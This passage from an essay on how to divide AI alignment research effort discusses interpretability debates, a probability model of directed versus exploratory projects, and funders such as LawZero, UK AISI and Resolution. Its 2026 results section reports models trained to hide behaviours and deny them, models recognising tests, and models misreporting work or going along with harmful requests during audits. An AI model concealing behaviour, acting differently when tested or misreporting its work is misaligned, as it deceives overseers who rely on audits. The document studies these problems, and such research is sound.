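The first is that it would make hidden problems easier to diagnose. He compares today's methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. A programmer with a proper debugger can see the program's whole state and often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. The second is that future systems will probably differ a great deal from current ones, and people who know why an alignment method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

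Gao also argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can propose an explanation of one part of a network, disable everything the explanation leaves out, and measure how much worse the network performs. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these measures, so researchers use weaker measures, on which they can see improvement. A 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved over two dozen components with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 in all. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models designed to be easy to interpret.

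One commenter replied that full understanding is impossible because a capable AI contains far more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. The commenter saw little difference between Gao's approach and Nanda's if Gao would settle for good approximate explanations, but still wanted some researchers to pursue Gao's approach because its results seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

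Gao and Nanda both have a theory of impact and measure their progress, but they disagree about what to measure, and each side can point to a risk in the other's approach. Nanda's team spent a year making reconstructions more accurate without learning how useful that accuracy was. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the opposite worry, that researchers who judge their field by task performance will neglect understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* agrees with the pragmatic side that research has to be grounded in real behaviour and data, but holds that both sides miss something. The deadline objection depends on how soon each approach would produce useful results. Gao's next milestone is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018, which suggests that understanding today's largest systems in the same way is a long way off.

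### Results from 2026

A series of results from 2026 shows that proxy tasks can produce rapid progress. In February, Sheshadri and colleagues released *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. An AI investigator tries to find the behaviour with a set of tools, one of which steers the model towards honesty. The original steering tool did not help on the two groups of models used in a later comparison. The investigator found about 35–39% of the hidden behaviours with it and 42–44% without steering.

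Two months later, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reported a rate of about 83–91% on the same groups. The paper attributes this to a more careful way of applying the steering and a new set of contrasting examples for calculating the direction. With a shared test, a second team could see that a tool was failing and replace it within weeks, much faster than the lags in medicine. But this team was assessing its own tool, and it tested models with deliberately planted behaviours. A tool that finds planted behaviours may miss ones that arise by themselves, which is the risk the Google DeepMind team described with its lie detector example.

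More realistic tests are an alternative to steering. The Google DeepMind team had favoured steering to counter models' awareness of being tested, partly because truly realistic tests are very hard to build. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tried to build such tests without steering. Its audits place a harmful request inside long stretches of routine work, or build up to it gradually. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of transcripts in which the model clearly went along with a harmful request that looked legitimate rose from four to 19. With Claude Opus 4.8, the number with clear cases of misreporting during long tasks rose from five to 14.

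The older audits were too short, and gave the models too few tools, for such behaviour to occur, so steering could not have revealed it there, however well it suppressed the models' suspicion. The newer work was directed research on the same problem that Lindsey's team had approached by steering, and it found different kinds of failure. The two methods may well be complementary, since a realistic test can still fail if the model recognises it as a test.

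Models have kept getting better at recognising tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effect on its behaviour has been modest so far. The steering experiment began with somebody wondering what would happen, and another of Anthropic's system cards shows that the company made it part of at least one later audit.

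## How to divide effort between directed and exploratory research

A directed project can be the best choice for each alignment researcher individually and still be a poor choice for all of them at once. If 100 teams work from the same specification and it is wrong, they all fail. Anyone dividing a field's effort therefore has to consider both how likely each project is to succeed and which projects would fail for the same reason.

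### One hundred researchers

Suppose a field has 100 researchers with one project each, and its favoured specification has a 40% chance of being right. A directed project succeeds 5% of the time if the specification is right and never if it is wrong, so its overall chance of success is 2%. An exploratory project has a 0.5% chance. Someone choosing a single project should choose the directed one.

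If n of the 100 projects are directed and the rest exploratory, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.995^(100 − n) × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95^n).

The first factor is the probability that every exploratory project fails. The bracketed term is the probability that every directed project fails, which is 1 if the specification is wrong and 0.95^n if it is right.

| Division of 100 researchers (illustrative figures) | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
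|---|---|---|
| All directed | 40% | 2 |
| 70 directed, 30 exploratory | 47% | 1.55 |
| 50 directed, 50 exploratory | 51% | 1.25 |
| 35 directed, 65 exploratory | 52% | 1.03 |
| 20 directed, 80 exploratory | 50% | 0.8 |
| All exploratory | 39% | 0.5 |

The even split does well because the second 50 directed researchers add little. If the specification is right, the first 50 already have a 92% chance of a success, and doubling them raises this only to 99%. Moving half the field to exploration therefore lowers the chance of a directed success only from 40% to 37%. The 50 exploratory researchers have a 22% chance of a success whether or not the specification is right, which brings the overall chance of a success to 51%. The best division has about 35 directed researchers, but anything from 20 to 70 comes within five percentage points of it, so the exact proportions matter much less than having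 some of each.

The best split depends on how sure the field is of its target. On these figures, an even split beats putting everyone on either directed or exploratory work if the specification has between a 24% and an 80% chance of being right. The best split also depends on the size of the field. Ten researchers whose specification has the same 40% chance of being right have a 16% chance of a success if all of them do directed work, 11% if they split evenly and 5% if all of them explore. Directed work does best here because ten researchers are too few to run out of good chances on the main target.

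Measuring a field by its chance of at least one success assumes that one is enough. If alignment instead depends on many small improvements that add up, the average number of successes is the better measure, and in the table that average is highest when everyone does directed work. Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo disagree about incremental progress, and someone who agrees with Shah that such improvements could be enough has less reason to put effort into exploratory research.

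### Which assumptions matter

For simplicity, the calculation assumes that projects are independent apart from the shared specification, that every success arrives in time, and that work on a wrong target has no value. It also assumes that people will recognise a useful exploratory finding even if they have misunderstood the problem. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Change (illustrative figures) | All directed | Even split | All exploratory |
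|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 51% | 39% |
| Only a fifth of exploratory successes arrive in time | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Only 74% of directed successes arrive in time | 39% | 49% | 39% |
| All exploratory projects depend on one assumption with an even chance of being true | 40% | 49% | 32% |
| A project with the wrong target still has a 0.1% chance of helping | 45% | 53% | 39% |
| Exploratory findings help only if the specification is right | 40% | 38% | 16% |

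The case for exploration is much weaker if its findings arrive late. If only a fifth arrive in time, an even split does only as well as putting everyone on directed work, and the best mix reaches only 41%. If, in addition, only 74% of directed findings arrive in time, the even split does slightly worse, at 37% against 39% for directed work alone.

Explorers can also fail together, for example if they all study today's neural networks and the decisive systems turn out to work differently. The fourth row gives each explorer a 1% chance of success if the shared assumption is true and none if it is false, so the average is still 0.5%. This shared risk hurts a field of only explorers much more than a mixed one, which also has directed projects to fall back on.

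If misdirected projects can help by accident, the all-directed field gains the most because it has the most of them. The even split still leads unless a misdirected project's chance of helping is about 0.4%, nearly as high as an exploratory project's. But if exploratory findings also arrive late, the table's 0.1% chance is enough to put the all-directed field ahead, 45% to 43%.

In the last row, exploration adds nothing when the specification is wrong, which is when a mixed field needs it, so an even split does slightly worse than directing everyone. A funder who wants to insure against a wrong specification should therefore prefer explorers whose findings would make sense to people who don't share that specification.

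Directed work on a second target is another way, besides exploration, to insure against the first target being wrong. Suppose a rival specification has a 20% chance of being right, and at most one of the two specifications can be right. Assigning 50 researchers to each gives a 55% chance of a success, compared with 51% for the even split between directed and exploratory work. Assigning the second 50 to the rival is better than assigning them to exploration as long as the rival has more than about a 15% chance of being right. If that chance is 20%, dividing the field roughly into thirds, with one group on each specification and one exploring, raises the chance of a success to 57%. The argument from shared failure therefore supports variety in research, which can come from a second target as well as from exploration.

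### Findings that also speed up AI

So far we have assumed that a finding that doesn't help with alignment wastes only the researcher's time. But somebody who learns how neural networks work may also learn how to make them more capable, which could bring the deadline nearer. The fixed-goal objection treats uses outside alignment as irrelevant, but using a finding this way would harm every other alignment project.

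In the illustrative figures, the deadline is five years away and both kinds of work have a median lag of three years. The all-directed field then has a 39% chance of succeeding in time, and the evenly split field has a 45% chance. If the exploratory half brings the deadline forward by a year, the split field's chance falls to 42%, which is still better than directing everyone. If it brings the deadline forward by two years, the chance falls to 37%, which is worse than directing everyone.

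Fifty researchers doing exploratory work would rarely speed up AI by a whole year, because AI companies employ far more people and would make many of the same discoveries anyway. But one important idea could have a large effect. Directed alignment work can speed up AI too, since a method that makes a model do what users want also makes it a better product. Whether a project is exploratory is therefore only a rough guide to its effects, and the comparison should be between the effects of particular projects.

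### Dai and Ngo on curiosity

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his early work on cryptocurrency, raised an objection of this kind to Ngo's defence of open-ended curiosity. Dai agreed that curiosity often drives important science and said it had driven most of his own work. But he thought it had also been the main driver of AI progress, perhaps replaced by money and power in the last few years, and so had helped create the danger alignment researchers now face. He would hesitate to encourage more people to follow their curiosity, even within AI safety. He suspected that some of his own interests, including cryptocurrency, might have done more harm than good.

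Dai was especially worried about what he calls illegible safety problems, which developers and policymakers are unlikely to notice or understand. If researchers solve only the problems everyone can see, developers may feel safe enough to go ahead while the rest remain unsolved. This worry applies at least as much to directed work, because a team with a well-defined target has usually chosen a problem that others can see. Dai recommends careful reasoning about consequences, which he thinks people need more when the world changes too fast for them to rely on old habits.

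Ngo answered that AI researchers in the first few decades really were trying to understand how thinking works. In his account, deep learning, and especially making networks ever larger, took over when the field put that aim on hold and pursued scores that were easier to measure. The danger would then come from too little curiosity. He admitted that it is easy to make a theory like this fit the past, and suggested a test. If he is right, researchers should have avoided deep learning partly because they thought it explained nothing about cognition. He suspected they had but hadn't checked.

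Even a positive result would not answer much of Dai's objection. Critics may have dismissed neural networks for explaining too little, while the few people who kept working on them were intensely curious about how brains learn. A historian could judge between the two accounts only by examining what motivated the people who made the decisive advances, and whether others would soon have made them for commercial reasons.

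Whatever motivated earlier researchers, the fundamental science that Ngo wants could also help a company build more capable systems. He is aware of this tension and has described his position as defending science to fix risks that earlier science caused. The most useful evidence for a funder would be a record of how often developers used a sample of past alignment findings, both directed and exploratory, to make systems safer, and how often to make them more capable. Neither Dai nor Ngo offers such a record. If exploratory findings sped up AI much more than directed ones for each contribution to safety, Dai's caution would be a good reason to fund less exploratory research. If the two kinds of work had similar side effects, the choice would again depend on success rates and lags.

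Ngo and Dai also disagree about whether anyone can make these judgements well. Dai conceded that people are very bad at reasoning about consequences, and Ngo replied that this is a reason to look for strategies that don't depend on such reasoning. A funder can't entirely follow that advice, because even backing curious people is a bet on the consequences of their work.

### Preparing for more than one deadline

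One way to divide effort is by how soon the work should pay off. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call their version "anytime preparedness". Because nobody knows when AI systems will become hard to control, they propose running quick projects alongside ambitious ones, so that the best results so far are ready whenever people need them.

Bengio and colleagues' short-term project is a guardrail, a system that checks what another AI is about to do. They plan to train an existing advanced model further to generate hypotheses about what might happen if an AI fulfils a request. The guardrail uses these to estimate how likely the worst outcomes are, and it blocks the action if the risk is too high. The long-term project is "Scientist AI", which researchers would train from scratch. One part proposes theories that explain the data, and another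 weighs those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer is true. It is meant to have no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues expect stronger safety guarantees from this design because today's models learn to imitate people and pursue rewards, both of which can lead to deception.

This is sensible protection against an uncertain deadline. Under the illustrative lags given earlier, hardly any slow research becomes useful within two years, so a group with only a long-term project would have almost nothing to offer if the deadline came early. But both projects rely on a predictor that can recognise dangerous actions, so both will fail if nobody can build one that does this reliably. Bengio and colleagues also require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so developers would have to keep improving the quick version as models advance.

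Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to pursue this plan. At its launch in June 2025 it had 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). LawZero has been working on the long-term project alongside the short-term one, though two projects are a lot for so few people. In July 2026 it released a paper with a mathematical argument for the safety of Scientist AI, which it describes in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Later that month LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and test the system's main components at scale.

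### Turning gaps into problems that outsiders can solve

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spreads its money over many more people. Its Alignment Project is an international fund that pays researchers in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science to work on alignment. The fund matters to the serendipity argument because it gives mathematicians a way to help without relying on luck.

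UK AISI's alignment team explains the method in its 2025 research agenda. The team takes a proposed way of aligning AI and sketches a safety case, a structured argument that the resulting system would be safe. The sketch shows which steps lack support. Where possible, the team restates each gap as a well-defined problem in an existing field, then looks for experts in that field who don't yet work on alignment.

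The team's main example is debate, in which AI systems train on a game meant to reward honest and accurate answers. A developer who relied on debate would have to defend four claims: that training taught the systems to play well, that systems playing well earn their reward by being correct, that the systems will behave similarly after release, and that being right most of the time is safe enough. The second claim has a known gap, because a dishonest player can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest player would need exponentially longer to find the flaw. A specialist in computational complexity can work on that problem without knowing much about AI.

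Such a specialist is doing directed research, although her field looks distant from alignment. The fixed-goal objection applied to pure mathematics that somebody only hopes will be useful, whereas the institute has identified the use of her work before she starts. The team believes that ten times as many theorists could work on the problems already available, most of which don't depend on progress on the others. If so, much of alignment theory can proceed in parallel, contrary to what Nate Soares's model of serial work might suggest. However, solving the separate problems may not produce the new concepts he thinks the field needs.

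UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The fund had grown from about £15 million to £27 million, or roughly £450,000 per project. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the awards to 20 February 2026. Shortlisted applicants worked with the institute's staff to sharpen their theory of change, also called a theory of impact.

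UK AISI's selection rules favour directed work. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for a well-defined problem, clear objectives, tangible outputs and a path to practical use. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. Someone who wanted to spend a year finding out which problem matters would struggle to meet these conditions. Yet Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who advises the fund, says on UK AISI's website that the goals of alignment are simple to state but still need much work to make concrete.

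The fund does leave some room for other approaches. The Alignment Project says it deliberately chose areas that it thinks AI safety researchers underrate, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* invites proposals on problems outside its list. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, UK AISI says it hopes researchers will propose "new or different abstractions" for describing AI systems' incentives. One grant went to a group that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. As part of their project, they study how an AI system's behaviour changes if its designers make it deliberately forget things, an option that has no close parallel in dealings between people. This work is closer to exploratory research, though it has a definite subject.

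Even a project with a clear safety purpose can have side effects that a funder has to weigh against its benefits. Under another grant, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new way of training neural networks, which they hope will make the result easier to predict and steer towards safer outcomes. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. Predictability could help with alignment, but a faster and better training method would help anyone who wants more capable AI.

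By August 2026 the fund had closed to applications. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

### Resolution's bets

Several people from the institute's alignment team left to found Resolution, a non-profit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. They joined forces with Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. In its launch announcement, Resolution says superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and that the AI companies' mainly experimental work is unlikely to justify confidence beforehand that things will go well. It wants principled reasons to expect that a system that behaves well under supervision will also behave well where people can't easily control it.

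Resolution doesn't claim to know which theory will supply those reasons. It plans a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, any or all of which could fail, in the hope that a single success would raise confidence. As in the example of 100 researchers, the measure is whether at least one succeeds. Its founders also think that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few bets, and they chose to stay independent partly to avoid the pressure to do the same. Research directors will have considerable freedom to choose what their teams study.

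Resolution keeps its teams in one organisation because it expects them to fill gaps in each other's work. For example, learning theory might help developers find when during training they can best influence a model, and research on debate might help them decide what to teach it then. If groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have few chances to combine those ideas. The calculation with 100 researchers leaves out such combinations, which could make a mixed field more productive than its projects would be separately.

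Resolution's budget is large for this field. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in basic funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project at $7.5 million, which the institute counts as £5.6 million. At that exchange rate, the whole £27 million fund is worth about $36 million, less than a quarter of Resolution's grant. Resolution will spend the money on staff, AI systems that help with research, and small and medium-sized experiments, but it rules out large training runs.

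The plan's greatest weakness is that many of its projects could disappoint for the same reason, because Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research. It plans to check automated work with both proofs and experiments, since a claim that survives both is less likely to be wrong. But it admits that AI systems make mistakes that are hard to catch when judging the work requires good research taste, and it isn't confident that automation will succeed in time. Because the bets share this reliance on automation, the chance that at least one pays off is lower than their individual odds would suggest, as it was for the explorers who shared an assumption.

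Resolution has made room for slow, curiosity-driven work. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen introduces a group of theorists who want to change how people understand minds. They study questions such as how minds form concepts and whether game theory needs better foundations. Gillen argues that researchers should be motivated by curiosity as well as the wish to reduce risk, because those who lack curiosity can easily drift away from the deep confusions they need to resolve. He also says that this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he gives higher priority to delaying it.

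Gillen had worried that research on automating alignment might make AI more capable in general. His best guess is that Resolution will concentrate on using existing abilities well and avoid work that might improve general ones. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after reviewing whether a finding could also do harm. In practice, that review answers part of Dai's objection, but only if reviewers can recognise a dangerous finding before anyone has used it.

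LawZero, the Alignment Project and Resolution are also less independent than they might seem. LawZero received a grant from the Alignment Project, Resolution's founders include people who ran that fund, and Resolution lists Scientist AI among the ideas that interest it. In its 2025 agenda, UK AISI observed that several research programmes, including debate and Scientist AI, have roughly the same target, which is honesty. The institute has good reasons for choosing this target, since a deceptive system could hide any other fault and honesty is easier to define than most parts of alignment. But if an honest system turned out to be far from an aligned one, much of the work at all three organisations would lose value at once. The fund's economics projects and its work on stopping harmful actions that a system attempts offer some protection, as does Gillen's team.

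### What a funder could ask of an exploratory project

An exploratory researcher often can't say how her findings will reduce the risks from AI, so a funder who insists on a full theory of impact may get an invented one. She can still say how closely her work relates to alignment, how long its findings would take to become useful, what progress would look like and when she would stop.

How close a project is to alignment depends on what it studies and on how many views of alignment would make its findings matter. A study of how language models represent being tested is useful to almost anyone who relies on such tests. A theory of concepts might matter under many views of alignment, but only after several more discoveries. A funder should also ask who else would want the results, because research closely tied to today's models can often help companies make them more capable.

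To estimate the lag, a funder can ask who would use a finding first and what they would have to do before it made a difference. If the safety team at an AI company could try it on their next model, the lag is probably short. If someone would first have to develop a new branch of theory, the funder is betting on a late deadline, as Gillen acknowledges about his own team. That bet can still be reasonable if later researchers couldn't speed the work up. In the illustrative portfolio, an even split was worthwhile only if more than about a fifth of exploratory successes arrived in time. A funder could therefore reasonably support a few projects whose successes are less likely than that to arrive in time, but not fill half a portfolio with them.

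Signs of progress should be visible to someone who doesn't already believe in the project. An experimenter might correctly predict how a model will respond to a certain change. A theorist might produce a definition that lets other people solve a problem they previously couldn't even state. Some good projects will show no such signs early on. One reader of the Google DeepMind team's case for proxy tasks suggested allowing these only if researchers explain why a test is hard to find and why the work is worth continuing without one. He warned that such arguments are harder to get right and take other researchers more effort to check.

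The stopping rule is most useful if the researcher and funder agree on it before the work begins. Suppose exploratory projects take four years and a check after the first year stops half of them. The average project then takes 2.5 years of work, so the same budget pays for 1.6 times as many projects. If the check wrongly stops a quarter of the projects that would have succeeded, the budget still produces 20% more successes. If it wrongly stops more than 37.5% of them, the funder would do better without the rule. A check after a year suits a four-year theoretical project better than the two-week limits that Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses, because theorists may have little to show at first.

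Existing grants come close to this. The Alignment Project's milestones let the institute regularly review a project, but a researcher who has to deliver what she promised may be reluctant to report that she has found a better question. For exploratory work, a milestone could instead be a decision to continue, change direction or stop, with a written reason. The condition Resolution announced for its extra $52 million concerns hiring and computing, so it doesn't test whether the research is working. Funders could also publish a list of the projects they stopped, which would help later researchers estimate how often exploration succeeds.
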